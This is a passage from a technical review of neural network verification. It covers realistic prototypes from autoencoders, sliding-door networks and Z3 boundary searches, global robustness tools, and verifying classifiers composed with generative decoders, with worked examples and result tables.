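In some models, decoding a code from the hollow centre ruins the image. In *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024), Bodin, Stere and colleagues averaged the codes of 3 to 25 photographs of the same class in Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose codes look like random noise. The average of $K$ independent codes of this kind is shorter than a normal code by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$. A classifier recognised the right class in 0.286% of the images decoded from plain averages, compared with 46.3% when the averages were rescaled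 to the usual spread.

Digit autoencoders should be less affected, because the codes of one class have much in common and averaging preserves what they share. Results on traffic signs support this. In *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025) trained a conditional VAE on 43 types of German road sign. Its decoder receives the class label along with the code. The VAE penalty pulls the codes towards zero, so the all-zero code serves as a centre for every class. They decoded this code with each sign's label, then drew random codes from wider and wider ranges around it and ran a classifier on the decoded images.

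| Largest change to each coordinate (standard deviations) | Images misclassified | Average probability given to the right class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the centre) | 0% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 97.0% |
| 1 | 7.9% | 90.8% |
| 1.5 | 18.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | 32.8% | 66.0% |

The classifier read all 43 central images correctly. That is good news for the quality of decoded centres, at least with a VAE, but it also suggests that a prototype is close to the easiest input in its class. A correct answer on the prototype itself is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the class. (Some of the errors further out may be the decoder's fault, since Speth and colleagues note that distant codes can decode to unrealistic images.)

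Zhang and colleagues judge their prototypes by eye. They print the prototypes and describe them as meaningful, with "explicit semantics", but report no realism score or ratings by other people. For ten or even a hundred digits, visual inspection is a reasonable way to find a missing stem or a 9 among the 7s. It is less reliable for judging realism, because a prototype could be an obvious 7 and still have softer edges than any scanned 7.

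### Other sources of representative images

The most obvious alternative is the real training image whose code is nearest to the average. It needs no decoder, is already labelled, and is realistic by definition. But it has one writer's quirks, and it doesn't solve the problem of the two groups. Among the six sevens, the nearest to $(0, 0)$ is the barred one at $(1.8, 0.1)$, at a distance of 1.803, and the next is a plain one at 1.811. With a difference of only 0.008, the choice between the two styles is nearly arbitrary, and both images lie on the edge of their group. Real images work well in place of decoded ones after clustering, when each centre has many close neighbours.

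One can also decode random codes to produce any number of images, but a plain autoencoder is a poor choice for this. *Regularising Inverse Problems with Generative Machine Learning Models* (2021) found that its codes sometimes fail to cover the standard normal distribution, and that codes from the wrong area produce poor images. Byun (2022) explains in *Manifold-based Testing of Machine Learning Systems* that even a VAE's codes can differ from this distribution. To correct this, he uses Dai and Wipf's method of training a second VAE on the first one's codes to learn their actual distribution.

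Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, used a two-stage model of this kind for MNIST and reported a realism score, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of features that a neural network extracts from generated and real images, and lower is better. Their generated digits scored 8.80, which they consider comparable to the best GANs. They needed 300,256 digits to find 1,000 that a classifier got wrong. When they checked those 1,000 by hand, only 663 were valid errors. The others had the wrong label or were too confusing for a person to read. So a set of images can have a good FID even when many of the failures, which are the images a tester cares about, are bad. FID would not have helped Zhang and colleagues much either, because it is meant for large collections and they had ten images per dataset, or a hundred with clustering.

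Sinvad, the test generator by Kang and colleagues, searches for ambiguous images instead of typical ones. It encodes a real image with a VAE and adds random noise to the code to make a population of new ones. It decodes each new code and rejects it if the classifier still gives the image its original label. Among the rest, it favours those closest to the original code. A genetic algorithm recombines and mutates the selected codes, and the cycle repeats. The result is an image just across the classifier's decision boundary. On MNIST, the classifier's probabilities for its top two classes differed by 0.06 on average for these images, compared with 0.996 for ordinary test images.

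To find out whether the images were realistic, Kang and colleagues recruited about 300 people per dataset. Participants rated how much an image resembled each of two digits or letters on a scale from one to five. The sum of the two ratings, which they called acceptability, averaged 6.12 for Sinvad's digits and 6.24 for real ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

This rules out static, which would score about 1 + 1. But nobody rated realism directly, and the sum is a rough substitute for it. A clear 7 scores about 5 + 1, and a smudge that looks a bit like both a 7 and a 9 gets the same total from 3 + 3. Sinvad's images were meant to be ambiguous, which makes them useful for finding where a classifier changes its answer, but unsuitable as centres of a region that is supposed to contain one class.

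Speth and colleagues apply the averaging idea to failures. They draw a random code for a given sign and take 20 gradient steps that lower the classifier's confidence in the right answer, moving no coordinate by more than 0.5. This raised the failure rate from about 8% to 76%. They then cluster the codes of the hard cases with HDBSCAN and decode the centre of each cluster for an engineer to inspect. HDBSCAN can find dense groups of any shape and leave out stray points, so it avoids two weaknesses of K-means.

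They tested this on a classifier they had made faulty by mislabelling 10% of its training images, chosen for their bright surroundings. For the "no passing" sign, one cluster contained 385 hard cases, and its centre decoded to a sign with a bright border. That centre was 0.41 from the average code of bright-bordered images, while no cluster in the healthy classifier was closer than 1.09. Such a prototype represents a way the classifier fails, so it could give a verifier a more demanding starting point than the average sign. But the method needs a decoder that can reconstruct the images clearly, and on CIFAR-100 all the reconstructions were blurred.

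### How many prototypes a class needs

Byun's coverage measure gives one way to approach this question. It divides each of the $d$ coordinates of the latent code into $k$ sections that hold equal shares of the training data, which cuts the latent space into $k^d$ cells. The coverage of a set of images $A$ is the fraction of cells that contain at least one of their codes:

$$\mu(A) = \frac{\text{number of cells that the codes of } A \text{ reach}}{k^d}$$

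Byun's two-dimensional illustration divides each coordinate into ten sections, which makes 100 cells, and its 45 digits fall in 34 of them. Some cells hold several similar digits. Decoding a point in an empty cell shows what kind of digit is missing.

Byun and Rayadurgam divided each of eight coordinates into three sections, giving $3^8 = 6{,}561$ cells, and encoded 28,000 images of each digit from EMNIST. The 7s fell in 22.7% of the cells, or about 1,489. The 1s fell in 14.1% and the 4s in 29.9%, so using the same number of clusters for every class looks like a poor fit. Ten prototypes of a 7 could occupy at most ten of the 1,489 cells, or 0.7%.

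That figure depends heavily on the grid. Two sections per coordinate would give only 256 cells. With the 64-number codes of Zhang and colleagues, even two sections per coordinate would give $2^{64}$ cells, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, and no dataset could fill a noticeable share of them. Byun suggests choosing $k$ to suit the testing budget, so the measure can be used to compare two sets of prototypes but not to determine how many are enough.

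It is also uncertain how much covering an extra cell helps to find failures. Byun selected test images that reached new cells and counted how many of them made a network fail. For one network that steers a car from camera images, 35% or 47% did, depending on the grid, compared with 16% of randomly selected images. For an MNIST classifier of the same general design, 7% did, compared with 11% of randomly selected images. The driving tests came from different conditions than the training data, which probably explains why selecting images that reached new cells worked better there.

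A prototype also has a region around it, which may extend over many cells. For verification, a more direct check would be to count how many sevens not used to train the autoencoder lie within $r$ of some prototype. Zhang and colleagues assume that meaningful inputs lie close to the prototype, but they don't report this figure. The count would also need a check on realism, because blur reduces L-infinity distances. A uniform mid-grey square is within 0.5 of every possible image, so at that radius it would cover every seven despite being useless as a prototype.

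## Searching near a prototype for inputs on the decision boundary

The solver searches near a prototype for an input that satisfies the rest of the query. Zhang and colleagues look for boundary samples, which are inputs for which two classes tie for the classifier's highest score. If the scores vary continuously with the input, the label cannot change without a tie. So when an image and a slightly altered copy get different labels, a boundary sample lies on the straight line between them. Knowing all the boundary samples would therefore show where every adversarial example could be.

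Not every tie is a fault. Some shapes are halfway between a 7 and a 9, and a good network should be undecided about them. A tie is worrying when a person looking at the same image sees a plain 7. Zhang and colleagues therefore define the adversarial dangerous regions of a network as the set of all $x$ for which there are an input $y$ and two classes $i \ne j$ such that

$$\lVert x - y \rVert_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad f(y)_i = f(y)_j \ge f(y)_k \ \text{ for all other } k, \qquad H(y) = i$$

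$H(y)$ is the label a person would give to $y$, and the distance can be L-infinity or another norm. A point $x$ is in a dangerous region if it is very close to a boundary sample that a person would assign to one of the two tied classes. A solver can handle everything in this definition except $H(y) = i$.

### How DeepGlobal finds boundaries

The idea of dangerous regions comes from the DeepGlobal framework, which grew out of earlier work at Peking University. In *Global Robustness Verification Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) start from a condition on the output, such as "class 1 has a higher score than class 2", and rewrite it layer by layer as a condition on the input. If we know which neurons are on, this is simple algebra. Suppose the two scores are $\max(0, u)$ and $\max(0, v)$, where $u$ and $v$ are the inputs to the last two neurons. If both neurons are on, class 1 wins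 when $u > v > 0$. If only the first is on, class 1 wins whenever $u > 0 > v$. Each on/off pattern gives one flat-sided region, and together these regions contain exactly the inputs that the network puts in class 1.

*DeepGlobal* (2021) describes a framework in which a rule generator lists all the potential boundaries between classes, a special network architecture keeps the list manageable, and a selection step picks out the real ones.

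DeepGlobal doesn't need a starting image or a region specified by hand. In *深度学习系统的覆盖测试与全局验证*, a doctoral thesis on testing and verifying neural networks, Sun (2023) calls it an "Oracle Problem" to define a class of images with simple constraints, because anyone who could do so wouldn't need the network. DeepGlobal therefore finds the boundaries first and then searches along them for inputs that are not noise.

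### Sliding-door networks

Listing every pattern is hopeless for an ordinary ReLU network, since a single layer of 100 neurons allows $2^{100}$ of them, or about $10^{30}$. Sun and colleagues designed a different kind of network, the sliding-door network, to reduce the number. It divides the $n$ neurons of a layer into groups of $k$ and treats each group as a unit:

- The first group whose values are all positive is the active door. The network multiplies its values by a constant $\alpha$ greater than 1.
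- The first group whose values are all negative is the inactive door. The network sets its values to zero.
- All other groups pass through unchanged.

For example, suppose four groups of two neurons have the values $(3, -1)$, $(2, 1)$, $(-2, -4)$ and $(1, 5)$, and $\alpha = 2$. The second group is the active door and the third is the inactive door, so the layer outputs $(3, -1)$, $(4, 2)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 5)$. The last group is also all positive, but it stays unchanged because it isn't the first such group. As the input changes, the doors can move from one group to another, hence the name.

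To know the pattern of a layer, we only need to know which group is the active door and which is the inactive one. Either may be missing, so each has $n/k + 1$ possibilities, and a layer has at most

$$\left(\frac{n}{k} + 1\right)^2$$

patterns. With $n = 100$ and $k = 10$ this is 121. The exact number is 111, because the bound includes ten cases in which the same group would be both doors. The numbers for different layers multiply, so two such layers have 12,321 patterns and five have about 17 billion. The method therefore copes well with wide layers but still grows exponentially with depth.

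The sliding-door design reduces accuracy somewhat. Sun and colleagues compared sliding-door networks with ReLU networks of the same size on MNIST. In the largest pair, each network had 220 neurons, which allows about 1.5 million patterns with sliding doors and $10^{66}$ with ReLUs. The sliding-door network labelled 95.45% of digits correctly and the ReLU network 98.28%. Sun and colleagues consider this drop acceptable, but the sliding-door network made more than two and a half times as many errors. The method also can't check an existing ReLU classifier, so anyone using one would have to train a sliding-door network to replace it.

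### The query and the loop

The earlier DeepGlobal used its autoencoder only after the solver had found an input. Zhang and colleagues put the condition on realism into the query itself, by replacing $H(y) = i$ with

$$\lVert y - P_i \rVert_\infty < r$$

where $P_i$ is the prototype of class $i$.

Sun's "Oracle Problem" warns about simple constraints like this one, but the warning applies to constraints that must pick out all the 7s and nothing else. A search region can be useful without containing every 7, as long as most of the inputs in it are realistic 7s.

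For a class $i$, a rival class $j$ and one activation pattern, the full query has five groups of constraints:

- **Input:** every pixel is between 0 and 1.
- **Activation pattern:** in each layer, all neurons in the chosen active door are positive and all neurons in the chosen inactive door are negative.
- **Forward pass:** each layer's values follow from the previous layer's through the weights, with a factor of $\alpha$, 0 or 1 for each group.
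- **Boundary:** classes $i$ and $j$ have equal scores, and no other class has a higher one.
- **Meaningful region:** every pixel is less than $r$ from the same pixel of the prototype.

Once the pattern is fixed, all of these are linear. For each pattern in turn, the program starts a new Z3 solver, adds the five groups of constraints, and excludes any input that meets the activation conditions of a pattern it has already tried. If Z3 finds a solution, the program saves it. The program then adds the current pattern to the list of those already tried.

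The exclusion is there because the activation constraints don't require a door to be the first group of its kind. An input whose second and fifth groups are both positive meets the conditions for either to be the active door, although only the second is. If the program tries the second group first, the exclusion removes this input from the later query. The order matters because a pattern with no doors in any layer has no activation conditions, so if it came first, the program would treat the whole input space as already searched. Zhang and colleagues list the patterns in numerical order, which puts the pattern with no doors last.

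A more serious weakness of the loop is that the published algorithm marks a pattern as tried whether Z3 finds a solution, proves that none exists, or reaches no result, for example because time ran out. An empty list of solutions therefore proves that there are no boundary samples only if Z3 proved every time that no solution exists.

The printed code for the forward pass also mistakenly uses a group's index where it needs a neuron's index. With 100 neurons in ten groups, this code would constrain the outputs of only the first 19 neurons. The formula elsewhere in the paper is correct, so this is probably a misprint and not an error in the experiments.

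A complete search would take about 1.1 million queries with one prototype per class, or 11 million with ten. These totals cover the 90 ordered pairs of a class and a rival among the ten digits, and two layers of ten groups each.

### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the network uses them as the scores of classes 1 and 2, so an image is in class 1 if its first pixel is brighter. Let the prototype of class 1 be $(0.8, 0.2)$. The network has no hidden layers, so there are no patterns to go through, and a boundary sample is any image in the box with $x_1 = x_2$.

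With $r = 0.2$, the first pixel must be above 0.6 and the second below 0.4, so they cannot be equal and no boundary sample exists. With $r = 0.35$, the first pixel can be as low as 0.45 and the second as high as 0.55, so the solver can return $(0.5, 0.5)$, which differs from the prototype by 0.3 in each pixel.

A boundary sample exists whenever $r$ is greater than 0.3. For any network with linear scores, this threshold is the lead of class $i$ over class $j$ at the prototype, divided by the sum of the absolute differences between their weights (ignoring the limits at black and white):

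$$r^* = \frac{f(P_i)_i - f(P_i)_j}{\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert_1}$$

In the example the lead is 0.6 and the weights are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so $r^* = 0.6/2 = 0.3$.

The image $(0.5, 0.5)$ is uniformly grey, so a person couldn't say which pixel is brighter, and an undecided output is correct. But the query counts every image in the box as a meaningful member of class 1, so it would return this one as evidence of a dangerous region. The smaller radius removes this false alarm.

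### What the experiments show

Zhang and colleagues ran the search on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For each class they looked for a boundary with the next class in numerical order (0 with 1, 1 with 2, and so on, and 9 with 0). If Z3 found nothing within the time limit, they tried other rivals until one worked or none were left. They also changed the boundary constraint to

$$f(y)_i = f(y)_j - \varepsilon$$

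for a small positive $\varepsilon$, so that the rival class wins narrowly. If a person would still put the image in class $i$, this is an actual error and not just a tie.

The results are pictures of one boundary sample and one adversarial example for each of the ten classes in each dataset. They establish that the query works in practice on images of 784 pixels, at least for some patterns and some pairs of classes.

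It is hard to conclude much more. They "set the radius of the adversarial region to 0.2", which could mean $r$, the size of the box around the prototype, or $\varepsilon$, the size of the dangerous region around a boundary sample. If they mean $\varepsilon$, they never give a value for $r$. They don't state the time limit, the number of neurons in the networks, or how often they had to switch to another rival. They also report no case in which Z3 proved that a box contained no boundary sample, so all the published results are examples of ties or errors rather than guarantees.

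They also didn't run the same search without the prototype condition, so we can't tell how much the condition improves the images or slows down the solver. If $r$ was 0.2, each pixel in a solution can differ from the same pixel in its prototype by at most a fifth of the brightness range. The images would then look like digits even if the network had no realistic boundary samples.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that generating enough boundary samples could reveal all the dangerous regions. But the loop saves only one solution per pattern and then excludes the whole pattern, whereas the boundary inside a pattern is a flat surface with up to 783 dimensions. Covering such a surface in a box 0.4 wide with boxes 0.1 wide might take around $4^{783}$ of them, or $10^{471}$. *DeepGlobal* avoids this problem by describing the regions through the boundaries, which a few inequalities can capture exactly.

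### Whether an empty search proves the box safe

For someone who wants a guarantee, the most useful outcome would be a proof that the box contains no boundary samples. Suppose the network labels the prototype $i$, and the solver rules out boundary samples between $i$ and each of the nine other classes. If the network is continuous, it must then label every image in the box $i$. Suppose instead that some image $x$ in the box had another label. The straight line from the prototype to $x$ stays inside the box. Class $i$ has the highest score at the start of the line but not at the end, so at some point another class must tie with it for the highest score. That point would be a boundary sample, which contradicts the solver's proof.

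The argument works for ReLU networks because they are continuous. In a sliding-door network, however, the values of a whole group can change suddenly when a door moves from one group to another, so the network is not continuous.

The two-pixel images show how this breaks the argument. Suppose a layer has two neurons, each in its own group, and let $\alpha = 2$. The first neuron computes $x_1 - 0.7$, and the second always has the value 1. Let the score of class 1 be 1.5 and the score of class 2 be the output of the second neuron.

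At the prototype $(0.8, 0.2)$, the first neuron has the value 0.1. It is active, so the network leaves the second neuron unchanged. The scores are 1.5 and 1, so the network predicts class 1. At $(0.65, 0.2)$, the first neuron has the value $-0.05$ and is inactive. The second neuron is now the first positive group, so the network doubles it. The scores become 1.5 and 2, and the prediction changes to class 2.

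The score of class 2 is always either 1 or 2, so it never equals 1.5. The search with $r = 0.2$ would find no boundary sample, even though the network gives the wrong answer in a quarter of the box. A search using the relaxed constraint with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ would also find nothing, because class 2 leads by exactly 0.5 in the part of the box with the wrong answer.

Sun and colleagues knew about these jumps. They mention in one of their proofs that a change of door causes a "mutation" in the neurons of later layers. Their method can account for this because it compares neighbouring regions and includes the boundaries where a door moves. But it finds the neighbours and estimates the sizes of the regions by random sampling, so it doesn't give a complete proof either. They demonstrated the full method on artificial two-dimensional data, and for their adversarial digits they shrank the MNIST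 images to 4 by 4 pixels.

Zhang and colleagues found that a larger $\alpha$ improved performance, but it also makes some of the jumps larger. Setting $\alpha = 1$ wouldn't remove all the jumps, because when the inactive door moves to an earlier group, the group it leaves goes from zero back to its negative values.

There is a simple repair, which is to replace the equality in the boundary constraint with an inequality:

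$$f(y)_i \le f(y)_j$$

The solver then searches the box for any image where the rival scores at least as high as class $i$. If no such image exists for any pattern or rival, the network labels the whole box $i$, even if the network is not continuous. This takes no more queries than before. It is also the local robustness query, centred on a prototype instead of a real image and usually with a larger radius. Any verifier for ReLU networks could run it, so using prototypes doesn't require sliding-door networks or a search for ties.

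### Global robustness without prototypes

Zhang and colleagues overlook some other work when they describe DeepGlobal as the only framework for verifying global robustness at the time. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) lists several exact methods from 2017 to 2022, though these mainly bound how much a network's scores can change and do not directly check whether its label changes. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* handles ordinary ReLU networks by putting two copies of the network in one set of equations, one for an input and the other for its altered version.

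Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen considered restricting their own method to meaningful inputs. They decided against it because a formal description of such inputs is "generally nonexistent". Instead they leave out inputs about which the network is unsure. Their property requires that whenever class $i$ leads every other class by at least $\delta$, the perturbation does not change the answer:

$$f(x)_i - \max_{k \ne i} f(x)_k \ge \delta \;\Rightarrow\; F(x') = i$$

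where $x'$ is any permitted alteration of $x$. Their tool, VHAGaR, looks for the smallest $\delta$ that makes this true. In one test on an MNIST network, the alteration was to blacken a 3 by 3 square in the middle of the image. Within three hours, VHAGaR found the exact lead above which this can never turn a 2 into a 3. The result holds for all possible images, including noise, so it also covers every real 2 with a large enough lead.

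Tools of this kind have improved quickly. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) reports that the previous best method for a similar property could handle about 15 ReLU neurons. The paper's tool, TwoSafe, verified a network with 500 neurons that recognises human activities, such as walking, from 561 sensor readings. It took 1.4 seconds to prove that if the network is more than 60% confident in its answer, changing every reading by up to 0.001 (on a scale from $-1$ to 1) does not change that answer. With changes of up to 0.01, it proved a weaker property, that two neighbouring inputs get the same answer if the network is more than 90% confident about both. With a 60% threshold, it found a counterexample.

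Unlike the Z3 loop, TwoSafe reports "unknown" when it has neither covered the whole input space nor found a concrete counterexample.

A confidence threshold excludes inputs where the classifier's top labels are tied, but it can still admit noise. Salvatore and colleagues found that an ordinary image classifier can be over 90% confident about an image of pure noise, and one such image near the decision boundary would block the proof. A box around a prototype would exclude most of these images, and it could be combined with a confidence threshold. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) defines global robustness over any rectangular region of inputs, so its definition applies to a prototype's box.

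Both kinds of condition can also exclude too much. Athavale and colleagues warn that a guarantee is empty if no input reaches the required confidence. They found no such input for the aircraft network ACAS Xu in a quick check, though they may have missed some. A prototype's box has the same problem if it contains no real images.

### Whether the box contains real digits

Zhang and colleagues assume that a meaningful 7 "should not be significantly different from the prototype". This is reasonable for the differences people see, especially with several prototypes per class, but it often fails for the L-infinity distance that the query uses. Moving a digit by a single pixel brings this distance close to 1, its maximum, so two ordinary 7s are often about as far apart as two images can be.

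Two images that are both less than $r$ from the prototype are less than $2r$ from each other, so a box with $r = 0.2$ can't contain two images that differ by 0.4 or more in even one pixel. In the example from Geng and colleagues, a test image of a 1 is 0.5294 from the closest training image, so any box of this size that contains the test image contains no training images. If most digits are this isolated, adding prototypes will not help much, because each new box could hold at most one real image from the dataset.

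A larger radius creates a different problem by admitting images that don't look like digits. For a box to contain two images with a pixel that is black in one and white in the other, $r$ must be greater than 0.5. At that radius, the boxes for all ten digits also contain the uniform grey square, so it would count as a meaningful example of every digit in the query.

Even a small box contains noisy images, since every pixel can change independently. The formula for $r^*$ suggests that the solver may need little noise to reach the boundary. Within one activation pattern the network is linear, and the smallest per-pixel change that reaches the boundary shifts every pixel by the same amount, up or down depending on its weight. Suppose class $i$ leads by 5 points at the prototype, and the weights of the two classes differ by 0.05 per pixel on average. These differences sum to $784 \times 0.05 =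 39.2$ over all pixels, so a change of $5/39.2 \approx 0.13$ in each pixel is enough for a tie (again ignoring the limits at black and white). The result is the prototype with noise added, and it is well inside a box with $r = 0.2$.

People could probably still read that image, so the box may be a fair substitute for $H(y) = i$ when the radius is small and the prototype is clear. A boundary sample in the box could be a real concern if someone might tamper with the images. The box is a much poorer substitute for the set of images that a scanner would produce.

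Changing the norm would not solve this. Zhang and colleagues allow other norms in their definition, although L-infinity has the advantage of keeping the constraints linear. Suppose that sliding a digit sideways flips 40 pixels between black and white. The Euclidean distance between the original and shifted images is $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$. Static that changes all 784 pixels by 0.22 moves the image almost as far, $0.22 \times 28 \approx 6.2$, so a Euclidean ball around the digit that includes the shifted version also includes the static. Neither norm accounts for which pixels change together. A decoder learns these patterns, and a small change to its latent code can slant or thicken a whole stroke.

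## Putting a decoder in front of the classifier

Zhang and colleagues use their decoder only to draw the prototypes, and then search in pixels. The decoder can also stay in the query. If we connect its output to the classifier's input, the two form a single network that takes a short code $z$ and returns class scores. The verifier then checks

$$\text{for all } z \in [-c, c]^d:\quad Q\big(f(D(z))\big)$$

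where $d$ is the number of coordinates in the code. The region is a latent box, in which every coordinate lies between $-c$ and $c$. An ordinary verifier can take this query as it stands, because the combination is just a deeper network with fewer inputs. If the verifier finds a code for which the property fails, decoding that code gives the image. Every counterexample is therefore a generated input, and none of them will be static unless the decoder can draw static.

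Two-pixel images show what this gains. Suppose the decoder is

$$D(z) = (0.6 + 0.2z,\ \ 0.3 + 0.2z)$$

so that the code controls the overall brightness, and suppose the classifier again answers "class 1" when the first pixel is brighter. For $z$ between $-1$ and 1, the images run from $(0.4, 0.1)$ to $(0.8, 0.5)$. The first pixel always leads by 0.3, so the property holds. The smallest pixel box that contains all these images also contains $(0.4, 0.5)$, which belongs to class 2, so the same property fails there.

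Interval bounds on the decoder's output would bring back the pixel box, but linear bounds preserve the lead of 0.3, because $z$ cancels.

### Robustness for most generated digits

Fijalkow and Gupta (2019) described an early version of the idea in *Verification of Neural Networks*. They wanted a guarantee for every real-life image of a class, and used the output of a GAN in place of those images. They trained a separate generator $G_i$ for each class $i$, so every output of $G_7$ is supposed to be a 7. The generator's input $z$ is a vector of random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution.

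A classifier is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-robust if, for every class $i$,

$$\Pr_z\Big[\text{for all } z' \text{ with } \lVert z' - z \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon:\ F(G_i(z')) = i\Big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

In other words, if we draw a random code and put a small box around it, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the classifier gives the intended label to every image decoded from that box. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the definition requires the intended label only on the image decoded from the random code. Fijalkow and Gupta call this case global correctness.

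The $\delta$ allows for some bad images. Having one generator per class also avoids the inevitable change of label between a 3 and an 8, because the generator of 3s should never produce an 8.

They propose estimating the probability by Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing many random codes, running a verifier on the box around each, and counting the proofs. With 10,000 codes, the estimate is within one percentage point of the true value with about 95% confidence. Each counted box has a proof, but the estimate for the whole distribution holds only with the stated confidence.

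Fijalkow and Gupta did not carry out this test, because a single check took from dozens of seconds to a few minutes. At a minute each, 10,000 checks for one digit would take about a week. They measured global correctness instead, which only requires running the classifier on generated images. They trained their "simple" GANs on the ordinary MNIST training set, and their "augmented" GANs on four times as many images, including rotated, sheared and shifted copies. The table gives the percentage of generated images to which the classifier assigned the intended label.

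| Classifier | Simple GAN | Augmented GAN | MNIST test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, standard training | 98.89 | 92.82 | 99.79 |
| Large, standard training | 99.38 | 93.80 | 99.80 |
| Small, augmented training | 97.84 | 95.2 | 99.90 |
| Large, augmented training | 99.25 | 97.66 | 99.84 |
| Adversarial training | 98.87 | 93.17 | 99.6 |
| Defensive distillation | 99.64 | 94.78 | 99.17 |

Every classifier scores above 99% on the test set, but those with standard training fall to about 93% on images from the augmented GAN. Some of the errors may be due to bad images. Five people correctly identified 96 of 100 generated digits, and the other four were "rubbish" or looked like a different digit. Four bad images in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 10%, and Fijalkow and Gupta don't say which kind of GAN generated the 100 digits. Bad images alone could therefore account for most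 of a 7% error rate.

The table is better evidence that the classifiers caused some of the errors. Augmented training raised the large classifier's accuracy from 93.80% to 97.66% on images from the same generator. So on nearly 4% of these images, the standard classifier missed a label that a network of the same size could learn.

Fijalkow and Gupta also conclude that the two robust training methods in the last rows help a network handle natural transformations such as rotation, but the figures hardly support this. Adversarial training scores 93.17% on the augmented GAN, which is within the range for standard training, and defensive distillation scores only about a point higher.

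Such results seem to depend heavily on how varied the generator's training data is and only slightly on which sample of the data it learns from. Fijalkow and Gupta trained two GANs on separate halves of the EMNIST digits, with about 17,000 images of each digit per half, and each classifier scored nearly the same with both. When they augmented the GAN's training data, the scores of the standard classifiers fell by about six points.

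Fijalkow and Gupta also searched for pairs of nearby codes whose images receive different labels. The search starts from a random code for an 8 and takes 16 steps. At each step it tries ten small random changes and keeps the one that most increases the score for 3. This search and a version that follows the gradient both succeeded in under a minute. The resulting images have no added static, but Fijalkow and Gupta judged their realism by eye.

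### Searching the latent box with existing tools

Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, turned the composition into a general procedure, which they call DFV:

1. Train a VAE or a GAN on the same kind of data as the network under test, and keep only its decoder or generator.
2. Connect the decoder to the network's input.
3. Rewrite the property as a statement about codes in a latent box. If the property has a condition $P$ on the image, apply it to the decoded image: $P(D(z)) \Rightarrow Q(f(D(z)))$.
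4. Give the combined network and the new property to an existing tool.
5. If the tool returns a code, decode it and report the image.

The experiment tested seven tools on a small Fashion-MNIST classifier. Three were verifiers (Neurify, VeriNet and nnenum), and four were attack algorithms, which can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist. Each tool ran five times on each of 20 properties, with a limit of one hour per run.

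The decoder was tiny, because all the verifiers had to be able to handle it. Its code had two numbers, its only hidden layer had 24 neurons, and the latent box had $c = 3$. The output layer was a further problem. Decoders usually end in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps each pixel between 0 and 1, but most verification methods assume networks made of straight pieces, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out. Of the three verifiers, only VeriNet supported a sigmoid. Toledo and colleagues therefore replaced it with two ReLUs,

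$$\text{ReLU}\big(1 - \text{ReLU}(0.5 - 0.25x)\big)$$

which rises in a straight line from 0 at $x = -2$ to 1 at $x = 2$ and is flat on either side.

The appendix to *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* gives the outcomes of the 100 runs per tool:

| Tool | Counterexamples, classifier alone | Counterexamples, with decoder | Timeouts and errors, with decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
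| DeepFool (attack) | 74 | 56 | 0 |
| BIM (attack) | 73 | 53 | 0 |
| FGSM (attack) | 71 | 48 | 0 |
| PGD (attack) | 85 | 71 | 29 |
| Neurify (verifier) | 59 | 7 | 93 |
| VeriNet (verifier) | 49 | 2 | 98 |
| nnenum (verifier) | 61 | 64 | 11 |

Toledo and colleagues attribute the lower numbers to the removal of irrelevant inputs, which is plausible for the attacks. For Neurify and VeriNet, however, timeouts account for almost all the missing counterexamples, so we can't tell whether those properties hold for the generated images. The third verifier, nnenum, found slightly more counterexamples with the decoder, and it had crashed in 39 of its runs without the decoder.

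Any image the decoder generates is also a valid input to the original query, so a counterexample found with the decoder also violates the original property. For one property, the tools found counterexamples only with the decoder. The smaller search space can evidently help a tool find errors it would otherwise miss.

### How realistic the counterexamples were

To measure realism, Toledo and colleagues trained another, larger VAE. They used it to reconstruct each counterexample 100 times, then compared the reconstructions with the original using a standard measure of structural similarity, on which a perfect match scores 1. A VAE trained on clothes can't reproduce static, so static scores close to 0.

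The median score was under 0.1 for counterexamples found without the decoder and above 0.6 for those found with it. Without the decoder, the attacks produced what looked like random noise, and the verifiers produced blocks of similar pixels. Most of the images found with the decoder looked somewhat like boots, trousers or sandals, and some were clearly recognisable.

The decoder therefore removes static. The scores are weaker evidence that the images were realistic, because the generated images tended to score higher than real test images, and a generated shoe can't be more realistic than a photograph of one. The generated images probably scored higher because VAEs produce smooth pictures, which are easier for another VAE to reproduce than real clothes with texture and creases. Toledo and colleagues acknowledge that other measures might give different results, and suggest studies with human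 judges.

They next trained 90 VAEs with codes of 1 to 32 numbers and one, two or four hidden layers, and ran PGD on each. (The tiny decoder and two for a drone bring the total to 93 generative models.) For codes of eight numbers, the median similarity rose from 0.58 with one hidden layer to 0.79 with four, while the number of counterexamples fell. Larger codes gave more varied images, some of them strange, such as a sandal that seemed printed on a shirt.

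The size of the box had a large effect on how many counterexamples the search found. With one of the best decoders, PGD found 25 at $c = 0.25$ and 95 at $c = 1.25$. A report that the search found no counterexample to a property therefore means little unless it gives the value of $c$.

### The 25 proofs

Toledo and colleagues report that, with the decoder, nnenum proved 25 problems it could not prove otherwise. There were only 20 properties, so the 25 must be runs, which would amount to five properties if repeated runs always agreed. This would be the most important result for verification, because it would show that removing unrealistic inputs can turn a false property into a provable one.

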